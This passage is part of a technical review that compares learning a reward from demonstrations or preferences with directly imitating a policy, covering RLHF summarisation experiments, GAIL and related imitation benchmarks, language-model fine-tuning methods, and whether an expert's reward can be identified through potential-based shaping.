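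### Explanations that Swamy and colleagues reject

A reward model trained on the original preferences labels the new summaries, so the labels add no information about what people prefer. The summaries might still make the training problem easier to solve, as extra digits make a Sudoku easier even when the solution was already determined. To test whether more summaries help, Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of posts for which the policy wrote them. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one.

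Another possible explanation is that offline training is worse at keeping the policy close to its starting point. Swamy and colleagues accept that this can contribute, but in their experiments both routes used the same method to keep the policy close. They also tested whether reward models benefit more from varied data. When all the summaries in the preference data came from one model and GPT-4o chose the winners, a further round of online training still raised the offline policy's win rate from 56.8% to 65.2%.

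The experiments could not rule out that reward models generalise better than policies. On held-out preferences at the smaller size, the ordinary reward model reached a likelihood of 0.593, compared with 0.567 for a reward made of summed log-probabilities. It was also better at picking the best of 25 new summaries. But this leaves open why two networks with the same starting point and the same data should generalise differently.

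### Easy to judge, hard to produce

The proposed answer is the generation-verification gap, which a task has when judging a result is simpler than producing one. A program can check a completed Sudoku using only the rule that no row, column or box repeats a digit. To fill in the grid one square at a time, it must choose digits that can lead to a full solution, starting with the first square.

A policy faces the same problem with every token. Under the maximum entropy model, the probability of a next token $a$ after text $s$ is proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a))$, where

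$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{\tau \text{ beginning with } s,\,a} \exp(r(\tau)).$$

Computing token probabilities from a reward requires a sum over every way of finishing the text. A learner that fits token probabilities directly is therefore fitting the result of a long calculation, while a reward model only has to fit the reward that goes into it. Rewards and policies correspond one to one, but computing the policy from the reward is much harder than computing the reward from the policy.

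Swamy and colleagues combine this with the observation that large neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when they can represent both. On this account, training the reward model yields a simple reward despite the model's size, and reinforcement learning then finds a policy that is optimal for that reward. The reward route searches only policies that are optimal for at least one simple reward, while the offline route searches all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the policy class contains all these optimal policies, the reward route gives the same result as maximum likelihood restricted to them.

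Some evidence suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters was nearly as good as one with 6.9 billion at choosing among summaries from a policy with 6.9 billion. Larger reward models also didn't help a small policy. However, the experiment only shows that the smaller reward model was large enough, and 1.4 billion parameters is still a long description.

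### Tests that shrink the gap

If this explanation is right, the reward route should lose its advantage when judging an output is as hard as producing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways, both with the smaller model.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* first tested summaries of only two words, which leave little to plan. Online training raised the offline policy's win rate by 1.3 points, from 21.9 to 23.2, compared with 9.6 points for ordinary summaries.

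They then scored ordinary-length summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary that the model isn't given. To compute this score exactly, a reward model would need the reference for every post, and copying that reference would produce a perfect summary. The offline policy scored 0.354 and the online one 0.352. A second pass of offline training reached 0.358, so the offline policy still had room to improve, but the reward model didn't improve it.

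Both results match the prediction, but they have other possible explanations. A post contains limited clues to the wording of a hidden reference, so the reward model may have been inaccurate, and an inaccurate reward model wouldn't help on any task.

The result for two-word summaries is compatible with Joshi and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees a saving in single-step tasks, because the two papers make different assumptions about the expert. Swamy and colleagues assume that the reward determines how often the expert gives each answer. In a one-step task with few possible answers, it is then easy to compute the policy and the reward from each other. Joshi and colleagues let the expert choose freely among the best answers, so the policy can be far more complicated than the reward even when the task requires no planning.

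### Does a good judge have to be a good writer?

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute part of this explanation in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They prove that a policy whose log-probabilities serve as a reward can learn to recognise good answers without learning to produce them. The supposed need to learn both had been proposed as one reason why such rewards are often less accurate than ordinary reward models.

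DPO's reward depends on how much more likely an answer has become since the start of training. To score correct answers above wrong ones by a given margin, the policy only needs to raise the probability of the correct ones by a constant factor. If the starting model writes a correct answer once in a trillion attempts and the factor is 1,000, the trained model can score every correct answer above every wrong one and still write a correct answer only once in a billion attempts.

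The test used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check, but no known method finds them efficiently in every network. A policy with a billion parameters never produced a valid route, but it learned to tell valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model.

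Razin and colleagues find a different cause. Rewards computed from log-probabilities depend heavily on the exact words of an answer, so training that raises the score of one wording can lower the score of a paraphrase. They trained both kinds of model to score answers higher if they agreed with a statement. On paraphrased answers, the ordinary reward models were right every time and the log-probability rewards only about 2% of the time. In more realistic tests with six models, ordinary reward models did better on paraphrases and translations, but had no consistent advantage when the subject changed, such as from general chat to mathematics or code.

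This weakens one piece of evidence for Swamy and colleagues' explanation, because the lower accuracy of log-probability rewards doesn't show that they were harder to learn. Sensitivity to wording could also explain the results of the two tests above. It should do less harm in both, since two-word summaries leave little room for paraphrase and ROUGE-L measures exact word matches. Separating the two explanations would require a task where judging an output is as hard as producing one but wording doesn't matter.

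However, the experiment with cycles doesn't refute the broader claim about policies. Fitting the preferences directly produced a model that was accurate as a judge but useless as a policy. A separate reward model would have been just as accurate, but the learner would still have had to find the routes.

Other work supports a statistical advantage under narrower conditions. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, construct a case in which the true reward is sparse, meaning that only a few of its many coefficients matter. Training a separate reward model then takes significantly fewer preferences than DPO to learn an effective reward. They also show that when the reward class doesn't contain the true reward, or the policy class doesn't contain the best policy, either method can perform better, depending on which class is wrong and how.

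Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) give another reason why reinforcement learning might narrow the search in *RL's Razor*. Among the many policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the starting model, while supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far away. They use this to explain why reinforcement learning preserves more of a model's earlier abilities. This narrowing depends on the starting model and would occur even if the reward were complicated.

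### Preferences are not demonstrations

The summarisation experiments used preferences, which, unlike demonstrations, include answers that somebody judged to be worse. A reward that scores every answer equally predicts each preference with a probability of only 1/2, so preference data soon provide evidence against it. Correct demonstrations alone never rule out this constant reward, but a learner can do so by also assuming that the expert chooses according to the maximum entropy model, under which a constant reward implies random behaviour. The conclusion then depends on that assumption.

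The equivalence carries over to demonstrations, since fitting a maximum entropy reward to them is the same as behavioural cloning if the reward class consists of the log-probabilities of the policies in the policy class. The six-point gap does not carry over, because it doesn't show how well a learner could find the reward from good answers alone. Swamy and colleagues expect their argument to apply to demonstrations too, and cite experiments with language models in support.

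*Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) restates a theorem by Setlur and others that is more relevant to this question. With $n$ examples, the reward lost by imitating experts who solve problems in varied ways can shrink only like $1/\sqrt{n}$, while the reward lost with a learned verifier shrinks like $1/n$. This gap can't hold for every varied expert, because maximum likelihood also achieves $1/n$ when the expert is optimal and its policy belongs to a small class. The verifier also learns from answers marked right or wrong, which is again more than demonstrations provide.

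Even for preferences, Swamy and colleagues didn't establish how much data the reward route saves. When they trained models by both routes on smaller and smaller fractions of the data, the gap between them stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points. Under their explanation, the gap should vanish with unlimited data, and they suggest that the full dataset is far too small for that. But a constant gap would also be consistent with an advantage unrelated to the amount of data.

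### What "simpler" has to mean

The number of parameters is a poor measure of simplicity because it treats every setting as equally plausible. A learner can instead favour short descriptions. Suppose the doubling rule gives a reward with a description of $b$ bits an initial weight of $2^{-b}$, using a code in which no description is the beginning of another. The initial weights then add up to at most 1, and the total never increases. After $M$ mistakes, the true reward has a weight of $2^{M-b}$, so

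$$M \le b.$$

A saving is still possible with a large reward model if the true reward is simple and training favours simple rewards. For example, if the true reward has a 20-bit description, the learner makes at most 20 mistakes, even if the class also contains every setting of a network with billions of parameters.

But a policy can have a short description too. If the learner knows how the environment responds to actions, "choose whatever scores best under this reward" describes an optimal policy and is only slightly longer than the reward itself. A learner with unlimited computing power could use that description, so there would always be an optimal policy that isn't much more complicated than the reward.

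The policy might still be harder to learn for two reasons. First, the expert may choose freely among equally good answers, as in Joshi and colleagues' theorem, which makes the policy more complicated however much computing power the learner has. Second, the learner's network may be unable to search for the best answer each time it produces a token, so it has to learn the results of that search from examples. Swamy and colleagues' explanation depends on this limit.

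The argument works only if a "simpler" reward means one that the learner's training method can find from fewer examples than it would need to find a good policy directly. The learner must also be able to carry out the search for a policy once it has the reward. The size of the networks isn't enough to determine whether either condition holds. Swamy and colleagues suggest comparing the complexity of real reward models and policies using interpretability methods, which examine the computations inside a trained network.

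## What do experiments show about how many demonstrations each route needs?

To compare the two routes directly, an experimenter would give both learners the same few demonstrations, keep adding more, and record how many each learner needs to reach a given score. Several studies come close, but in most of them the learner that infers a reward also gets something the copying learner doesn't, such as a complete map of the environment or millions of practice steps. If it needs fewer demonstrations, the extra access could be the reason.

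### Is a reward worth estimating?

Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013) asked this question in *Learning from Demonstrations*, first with theory and then with experiments. They treated cloning as a classification problem, with the expert's actions as the labels. Suppose the classifier $\hat\pi$ picks the wrong action in a share $\varepsilon$ of the states the expert visits, and no single reward is larger than $r_{\max}$ in size. Then

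$$V(\tilde\pi) - V(\hat\pi) \le \frac{2\, r_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, the right-hand side is $20{,}000\, r_{\max}\,\varepsilon$. The values of two policies can't differ by more than $200\, r_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only if the error rate is below 1%.

They compared this with a bound for SCIRL, an inverse reinforcement learning method they had helped develop. That bound has an extra term for errors in estimating what follows from the expert's actions. It also gets worse if the learned policy leads to states the expert rarely visits. They concluded that, in theory, estimating a reward "only adds errors".

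This comparison is weaker than it looks because the classification bound holds for any reward the expert might have, while the SCIRL bound applies only to performance under the reward that SCIRL inferred. Both are also just upper bounds.

Piot and colleagues generated 100 random decision problems, each with 50 to 100 states and 5 to 10 actions. Each action led to one of two to five possible next states. The demonstrations in each test came from a single trajectory of an optimal expert, 50 to 500 steps long. The researchers repeated each test with 100 different trajectories and measured how much of the expert's value each learner lost.

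The ranking of the methods depended on the expert's reward. When every state-action pair had its own random reward, classification did better than both SCIRL and a second reward method as the trajectories got longer. When at most 2% of the pairs had any reward, the reward methods improved and classification got slightly worse, mostly on short trajectories. When the reward depended only on the state, the reward methods improved further and beat classification.

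The number of unknowns helps to explain this. In a problem with 75 states and 7 actions, a policy consists of 75 choices. A separate reward for each state-action pair consists of 525 numbers, so it is a longer description than the policy. A reward that depends only on the state has 75 numbers, and a sparse one has at most 10 that aren't zero.

Piot and colleagues add another explanation. If rewards are everywhere, the expert's choice depends less on what happens later, and a mistake does little harm because similar rewards are available in the next state. But if the reward depends only on the state, one wrong action can lead the learner onto a bad path. They had no proof that this explains the results.

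The reward methods also had much more information than the classifier. They turned each reward into a policy with an exact planning algorithm that used all the transition probabilities. The classifier didn't have those probabilities, and because it stored a separate entry for each state, it could only guess in states the expert hadn't visited. A 50-step trajectory visits at most 50 states, but a learner that knows the transition probabilities can plan from every state. The experiment therefore shows that learning a reward with known transition probabilities can take fewer demonstrations than learning a policy without them, which fits the later theory for known dynamics.

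### When the environment changes

Piot and colleagues then changed the transition probabilities of each problem 50 times, keeping the same possible next states for each action. They used the expert's original policy as a benchmark, which is the best that a method can do if it only copies the expert.

When each state-action pair had its own reward, the original policy still did fairly well after the change, and classification was the best method. When rewards were sparse, the reward methods beat even a perfect copy of the original policy once they had enough data. They seemed to need less data to do this when rewards depended only on the state.

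In those cases, no number of demonstrations from the old environment would let a copying learner match the reward methods. The reward methods could plan again for the new environment, which required knowing how it worked. A robot without that knowledge would need practice to learn the new dynamics.

### Few recordings and millions of practice steps

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) made the comparison with neural networks and simulated robots. It introduced the method of that name (GAIL), which rewards the learner when a classifier labels its behavior as the expert's. Ho and Ermon recorded experts on nine control tasks and gave each learner between 1 and 25 trajectories, or up to 240 for a humanoid robot. Each trajectory contained about 50 state-action pairs.

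They also tested feature matching, which, like Abbeel and Ng's work, uses rewards that are weighted sums of known features. The table gives average scores from Ho and Ermon's results on six of the tasks. Higher scores are better, including when they are negative.

| Task | Trajectories | Expert | Cloning | Feature matching | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1 | 200 | 72 | 200 | 200 |
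| Hopper | 4 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 |
| Hopper | 25 | 3,571 | 3,384 | 3,331 | 3,561 |
| Half-cheetah | 4 | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 |
| Half-cheetah | 25 | 4,463 | 3,719 | 502 | 4,840 |
| Ant | 4 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 |
| Ant | 25 | 4,228 | 3,236 | −5,122 | 4,133 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 9,575 | 5,661 | 5,192 | 10,362 |
| Reacher | 4 | −4.1 | −11.0 | not reported | −67.2 |
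| Reacher | 18 | −4.1 | −4.8 | not reported | −8.3 |

On the hopper, a one-legged robot, GAIL matched the expert with four trajectories, while cloning needed 25 to reach 95% of the expert's score. On the half-cheetah, cloning reached only 83% with 25 trajectories.

GAIL's results also required training in the simulator, for 25 million steps on the hopper, half-cheetah and ant and 75 million on the humanoid. Four trajectories contain about 200 steps, so with that much data GAIL used roughly 125,000 simulator steps for each expert step on the first three tasks. Ho and Ermon note that the experts needed a comparable number of simulator steps to learn the tasks from the true reward. Cloning used no simulator steps for training, and 30% of its data was set aside to decide when to stop.

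Feature matching was trained with as much environment interaction as GAIL, so its scores show how much the choice of reward class matters. It matched the expert on cartpole and the hopper with the smallest datasets. On the ant, it did much worse than a random policy, which scores −70. On the humanoid, tripling the number of demonstrations barely changed its score. Ho and Ermon explain that such methods fail when no reward in the class describes the expert's behaviour well, a problem that more demonstrations don't solve.

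GAIL's advantage comes from practice, which lets it correct its actions based on where they lead. A small reward class has little to do with this advantage, because GAIL's classifier had the same network architecture as its policy and so about the same number of parameters. GAIL's goal is also closer to copying than to earning reward, since it is trained to match how often the expert visits each state and takes each action there.

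The cloning results are noisy. On a two-legged walker, cloning scored 5,947 with 11 trajectories but only 1,264 with 18. For the harder robots, each average covers 50 runs of a single trained policy, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary if the policy were retrained. A "trajectory" in these experiments could also be much shorter than a full run. The cartpole expert balanced its pole for 200 steps, but a recording contained only about 50.

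The reacher, a simple arm that must touch a target, was an exception. With four trajectories, GAIL scored below −43, the score for acting at random. Encouraging the policy to act more randomly raised GAIL's score to only −32. Cloning scored much closer to the expert.

Later experiments were more favorable to cloning. Foster, Block and Misra did not see its errors compound, and ten trajectories were enough for the larger networks in Viano and colleagues' tests. These studies show that cloning doesn't always need a large dataset, but they don't overturn Ho and Ermon's scores because they used different tasks and recordings.

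### A reward from five demonstrations

Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, varied the number of demonstrations used to learn a reward for a robot arm, which had to bring its hand within 10 cm of a target in 20 steps. Their method updates the policy using the current reward, then measures the cloning error, which is how far the new policy's actions are from the expert's. It then adjusts the reward so that the next policy update will reduce this error.

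The demonstrations covered targets in a cube with 20 cm sides. Szot and colleagues tested the learned reward in larger cubes by using it to train a new policy from scratch in each. The largest cube had 55 cm sides, and the 20 cm cube fills only 5% of it. The table gives success rates in per cent for BC-IRL and for AIRL, an adversarial method that resembles GAIL but learns a reusable reward.

| Demonstrations | BC-IRL, 20 cm | BC-IRL, 40 cm | BC-IRL, 55 cm | AIRL, 20 cm | AIRL, 40 cm | AIRL, 55 cm |
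|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99 | 100 | 69 | 97 | 84 | 42 |
| 25 | 99 | 99 | 56 | 95 | 84 | 48 |
| 50 | 96 | 91 | 70 | 96 | 88 | 40 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 76 | 96 | 93 | 38 |

Five demonstrations worked about as well as 100 on the original targets. In the largest cube, BC-IRL's success rates had standard deviations of 12 to 19 percentage points, so the differences are hard to interpret. Szot and colleagues write that fewer demonstrations hurt both BC-IRL and AIRL there, but AIRL's success rate was slightly higher with 5 demonstrations than with 100.

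The table has no column for cloning, so it doesn't show whether learning a reward reduced the number of demonstrations needed for this task. Cloning might also have worked with five.

Szot and colleagues compared the methods with 100 demonstrations. In the largest cube, the cloned policy succeeded 35% of the time, and a new policy trained on BC-IRL's reward succeeded 76% of the time. But only the new policy had been trained in that cube. BC-IRL's original policy, which hadn't been trained there, succeeded 48% of the time, so most of the gap appeared only when the learner could train with the new targets. That training wasn't enough by itself, since a new policy trained on AIRL's reward succeeded only 34% of the time.

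### Planning less far ahead

How much data a reward method needs also depends on how far ahead it plans. A discount factor of 0.99 makes a learner look about 100 steps ahead, while 0.9 makes it look about ten. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a learner should use the same discount factor as the expert.

The experiments tested two older inverse reinforcement learning methods on four kinds of grid world, with ten environments of each kind. The expert's discount factor was always 0.99. An error was a state in which the learner chose a different action from the expert. Both methods made the fewest errors when the learner's discount factor was below 0.99, whatever the amount of data. With limited data, the number of errors typically fell as the learner's factor rose, reached a minimum and then climbed steeply.

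The best factor was high when demonstrations were scarcest, because looking further ahead helped the learner extend what it had seen to nearby states. It dropped sharply as data increased, then gradually rose again. Holding back 20% of the demonstrations and picking the factor that best predicted them worked almost as well as choosing with full knowledge of the expert's policy.

Their explanation is that a longer horizon makes more policies optimal under some reward, so the learner overfits. But as they define this set of policies, its size doesn't depend on the horizon. Any deterministic policy is optimal at every discount factor under a reward of 1 for the action it takes in each state and 0 for all other actions. A simpler explanation may be enough: the further ahead a learner plans, the more the errors in its estimated reward add up.

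Both methods were given the environment's exact dynamics, and there was no cloning baseline. With abundant data, one of them made few errors even with a very short planning horizon, which is close to copying the expert state by state. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu connect this with an earlier finding by Spencer and others that simple cloning can beat inverse reinforcement learning when demonstrations are plentiful. Their main result also suggests that older comparisons may have underestimated reward methods by using the expert's own discount factor.

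### Language models without extra practice

The effect of each token on the text is known, so experiments on language avoid one source of unfairness in comparing the two routes. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) removed another in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by testing a method that learns only from the demonstrations and generates no text during training.

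The method, a version of inverse soft Q-learning (IQLearn), adds a penalty to the log-loss for each token $a$ that follows text $s$:

$$-\log\pi(a\mid s) + \lambda\left(v(s) + \log\pi(a\mid s) - \gamma\, v(s')\right)^2$$

Here $s'$ is the text after adding the token, and $v$ measures how good the text so far is. The expression in brackets is the reward that would explain the policy under the maximum entropy assumption. The penalty therefore favours policies that small rewards can explain, and setting $\lambda$ to zero gives ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The method computes $v$ from the scores the language model already assigns to tokens, so it doesn't need a second network.

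Wulfmeier and colleagues compared reward-based and supervised fine-tuning on T5 and PaLM 2 models with up to 3 billion parameters. The reward-based models did slightly better in summarisation and more clearly better on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems. They also gave more varied answers. A reward-based update took 4% longer than a supervised one for the smallest T5 model they timed and 31% longer for the largest.

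The experiments also varied the number of demonstrations, using subsets of GSM8k and of XSUM, a collection of news summaries. IQLearn performed better at every size, and its advantage was larger on smaller datasets. We would expect this if assuming a simple reward reduces the number of demonstrations needed. The comparison is unusually fair because both methods learned from the same text.

However, IQLearn's penalty could also explain these results just by reducing overfitting, which would help most with little data, whether or not the penalty had anything to do with the expert's goals. On the smallest XSUM subsets, the scores of supervised fine-tuning got worse as training continued, while those of IQLearn did not, so some of the gap depends on when training stops. The form of the penalty does seem to matter, because rewarding randomness, another common way to restrain a model, did not protect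 against overfitting as well.

The inferred rewards give little evidence that the model learned what makes a mathematical answer correct. When the method also trained on some of the model's own text, the rank correlation between the inferred reward and correctness on GSM8k was only 0.17, compared with 0.64 between the reward and a standard measure of summary quality. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that correctness is harder to infer because it depends only on the final number in the answer.

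Training on the model's own text made its answers more varied but hardly improved its accuracy on GSM8k. Wulfmeier and colleagues argue that this kind of training helps language models less than it helps robots, because a model can't take back a wrong token the way a robot can learn to regain its balance after a stumble.

### Language models that practise

A more recent method did get clear gains from practice. In energy-based fine-tuning, which Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, a model writes several short continuations of a text, and a frozen copy of the model turns each one into a list of features. In the basic version, continuation $\hat y_j$ receives the reward

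$$r_j = 2\,\phi(\hat y_j)\cdot\phi(y) - \frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq j}\phi(\hat y_j)\cdot\phi(\hat y_k),$$

where $y$ is the expert's continuation, $\phi$ gives the features and $n$ is the number of continuations. The first term rewards similarity to the expert's text. The second penalises similarity to the model's other attempts, which keeps it from writing the same thing every time.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on coding tests. The single attempt uses the most probable token at each step. Unlike the other methods, reinforcement learning with unit tests needs a program that checks each answer.

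| Training data and test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Energy-based fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning with unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 questions with solutions, single attempt | 48.4 | 48.3 | 54.8 | 53.5 |
| 100,000 questions with solutions, best of 16 attempts | 71.5 | 72.8 | 77.1 | 75.2 |
| 40,000 samples of raw code, single attempt | 47.3 | 50.4 | 54.8 | not possible |
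| 40,000 samples of raw code, best of 16 attempts | 70.2 | 74.7 | 76.9 | not possible |

With the same solutions, supervised fine-tuning didn't improve the model's score on single attempts, while energy-based fine-tuning raised it by 6.4 points. The gain in translation was much smaller, from 0.717 to 0.725 on a common quality score. These are each method's best results across several settings. Both methods made two passes through the data, but energy-based fine-tuning took longer per update because it had to generate text.

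Although the method uses reinforcement learning, it is closer to copying than to inferring a goal. If the features are detailed enough, only the expert's own distribution matches them perfectly. The model also became better than the fine-tuned one at predicting the expert's solutions, with a log-loss of 0.207 per token compared with 0.289. There would be no reason to expect this improvement if the method needed fewer demonstrations because it ignored the expert's style.

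Like Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning, this method matches the expert's average features, but the features come from a neural network, so nobody has to choose them by hand. They may not need to be very informative, since results were only modestly worse when Jelassi and colleagues used a network with random weights.

The experiments kept the size of each dataset fixed, so we can't tell from the gains how many demonstrations the method saves. Supervised fine-tuning might need twice as many solutions to reach 54.8%, or it might never reach it.

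Other methods use expert text to teach a model to reason when no program can check its answers. RARO (Cai and Provilkov, 2025) comes closest to classical inverse reinforcement learning. It trains a discriminator on expert reasoning and uses it as a reward, much as GAIL does for robots. RLP and Reinforcement Pre-Training, also from 2025, instead reward reasoning that helps the model predict what comes next in the expert's text, so they are a poor test of whether a goal is easier to learn than a style.

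### The missing experiment

Learning a reward most clearly reduced the number of demonstrations needed in control tasks where the learner could practise or already knew the dynamics. Even among these tasks, cloning did better on the reacher and when every action had its own reward. For language models, learning a reward usually gains a few points on the same data. The evidence that this gain grows as demonstrations become scarcer comes from Wulfmeier and colleagues' tests on subsets of the data. Swamy and colleagues also varied the amount of data, but they used preferences rather than demonstrations.

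These experiments hardly test the condition in Joshi and colleagues' theorem that the reward class is much smaller than the policy class. GAIL's classifier is as large as its policy, and IQLearn computes its reward from the policy. Feature matching uses a small reward class, and its results ranged from matching the expert with one trajectory to doing worse than chance. That range shows that performance depends heavily on whether the class contains a suitable reward, but it doesn't show how the number of demonstrations saved changes with the size of the class.

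A better test would use problems with many correct solutions and an automatic checker that only the experimenters can use. One group of models would learn from a teacher who always solves a given type of problem the same way, and another from an equally accurate teacher who switches freely between methods and wordings. Each group would include models trained by cloning, by learning a reward from a small class, and by a method such as energy-based fine-tuning, which trains on the model's own attempts but still aims to imitate the teacher. The number of demonstrations would range from perhaps a hundred to a hundred thousand.

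If the theorem holds for real language models, cloning should need many more demonstrations from the varied teacher than from the consistent one, while the reward learner should need about the same number from both. If the copying method with practice did as well as the reward learner, the saving in demonstrations would more likely come from the practice. If cloning did equally well with both teachers, the freedom to choose among good answers would matter less for these models than in the theorem, perhaps because pretraining has already taught them that many wordings are equivalent.

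## Can the expert's reward be recovered, and does it carry over to new situations?

The experiments so far scored learners on how well they acted, but a learner can act well with the wrong reward. That reward may lead it to act badly when the situation changes. Robert Lucas raised this problem in economics in 1976, arguing that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a model of their past behaviour can predict badly under a new policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give this as a reason to look for the specific reward behind someone's behaviour rather than any reward that reproduces it.

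Many rewards can fit an expert's behavior even when the learner has unlimited recordings and knows the dynamics, and the expert either acts optimally or makes random choices in a way the learner understands.

### Three rooms and two buttons

A robot moves between a hall, a kitchen and a cellar by pressing one of two buttons. In the hall, the left button takes it to the kitchen and the right one to the cellar. In the other two rooms, the left button does nothing and the right one takes it back to the hall. The robot earns 1 point for every step it spends in the kitchen, and its discount factor is 0.9. An optimal robot therefore goes to the kitchen and stays there.

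A learner who assumes only that the robot is optimal can explain this behaviour with a constant reward, under which all behaviour is optimal. A reward of 1 for the button the robot presses in each room and 0 for the other also explains it, but this just rewrites the policy as a reward.

There is a less obvious family of alternatives. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, called its potential, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

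$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. If the potentials are bounded, the total along a trajectory is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \hat r_t = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t + \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\left(\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \gamma^t\Phi(s_t)\right) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t - \Phi(s_0).$$

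The potentials cancel except for the one at the start, which the robot can't influence, so the same policies remain optimal.

For example, let the potential of each room be the total reward an optimal robot can expect from there, which is 9 in the hall, 10 in the kitchen and 8.1 in the cellar. Shaping then gives these rewards:

| Room and button | Next room | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
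| Hall, left | Kitchen | 0 | 0 |
| Hall, right | Cellar | 0 | −1.71 |
| Kitchen, left | Kitchen | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen, right | Hall | 1 | −0.90 |
| Cellar, left | Cellar | 0 | −0.81 |
| Cellar, right | Hall | 0 | 0 |

The shaped reward produces the same behaviour, but it only penalises pressing the wrong button and no longer shows that the robot values being in the kitchen.

### What different data leave open

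An expert who sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more about the reward than a perfect one. Under the maximum entropy model, the worse a button is, the less often the robot presses it. How often the robot makes each mistake therefore shows how much worse that button is, so a constant reward no longer fits its behavior.

The mistakes don't rule out shaping. Cao and colleagues prove that for any policy $\pi$ that gives every action a positive probability, and any numbers $v(s)$ at all, exactly one reward makes $\pi$ optimal for such a noisy expert and gives the states the values $v$:

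$$r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

Here $\lambda$ is the amount of noise and $T$ gives the transition probabilities. In the three-room example, the reward consists of six numbers, one for each button in each room. Three come from the policy, which gives the probability of pressing left in each room, and the other three are the room values, which the learner can choose freely.

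Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much about the reward other kinds of data leave undetermined. They let the reward depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action. In the table, a transition is a state, an action and the state that follows. The comparisons are a person's preferences between trajectories, with mistakes that follow the Bradley-Terry model.

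| Unlimited data | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| A noisy expert's policy in every state | Shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average |
| Recordings of a noisy expert | The same changes, plus any change to transitions that can never be reached |
| An optimal expert's policy, if it uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
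| Recordings of such an optimal expert | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in visited states and doesn't make it better to leave them |
| Comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and any change to unreachable transitions |
| Comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length | Only changes to impossible transitions |

Comparing fragments determines so much about the reward because a fragment can be a single step, or even empty. But this depends on the exact form of the person's mistakes and requires repeating each comparison many times.

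The ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Most of these data sources are enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment. Reward hedging likewise doesn't need to identify the true reward to match the expert. The ambiguity matters when someone wants to explain the expert's behaviour or use the reward in a new environment.

### What a second expert adds

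Shaping uses the expert's discount factor, so a shaped reward that explains one expert may not explain another with the same true reward but a different discount factor. Suppose a second noisy robot has a discount factor of 0, so it cares only about the present step. In the hall, neither button earns anything immediately under the true reward, so the robot presses each half the time. Under the shaped reward, with $\lambda = 1$, it would press left about 85% of the time, so watching this robot would rule out the shaped reward.

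Cao and colleagues prove that two noisy experts with the same reward are enough to identify it up to an added constant if their discount factors or environments differ in a way that determines the values $v$ up to one constant added to every state. Any two different discount factors do this in the three rooms. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions for two and three experts, including two who differ only in their discount factors.

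In practice, a small difference between the experts may not be enough to recover the reward. If the robots' discount factors are 0.90 and 0.89, a small error in estimating how often they press each button can cause an error about a hundred times as large in the reward. Cao and colleagues note this kind of instability. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that conditions that identify the reward from complete policies don't guarantee that a reward learned from finite demonstrations will transfer.

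A second expert may be unnecessary if the task has a deadline. At the last step, a noisy expert's choice depends only on the immediate reward and any terminal reward. One step earlier, it also depends on the reward the expert can get at the last step. If the reward function doesn't change over time and the learner knows the terminal reward, comparing the expert's choices across steps can identify the reward function up to a constant. In a three-state example from Cao and colleagues, seven steps are enough.

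A learner that can design environments has a more direct method. The learner first finds the best and worst states, then offers the expert a choice between staying in another state and a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst. By adjusting the odds until the expert is indifferent, the learner can measure that state's value relative to the best and the worst. Each choice halves the range of possible values, so ten choices narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. If the expert reveals its whole policy each time, the learner can test all states at once. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that the number of environments needed grows only like $\log(d/\varepsilon)$ for $d$ states and an accuracy of $\varepsilon$.

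### Estimating every reward that fits

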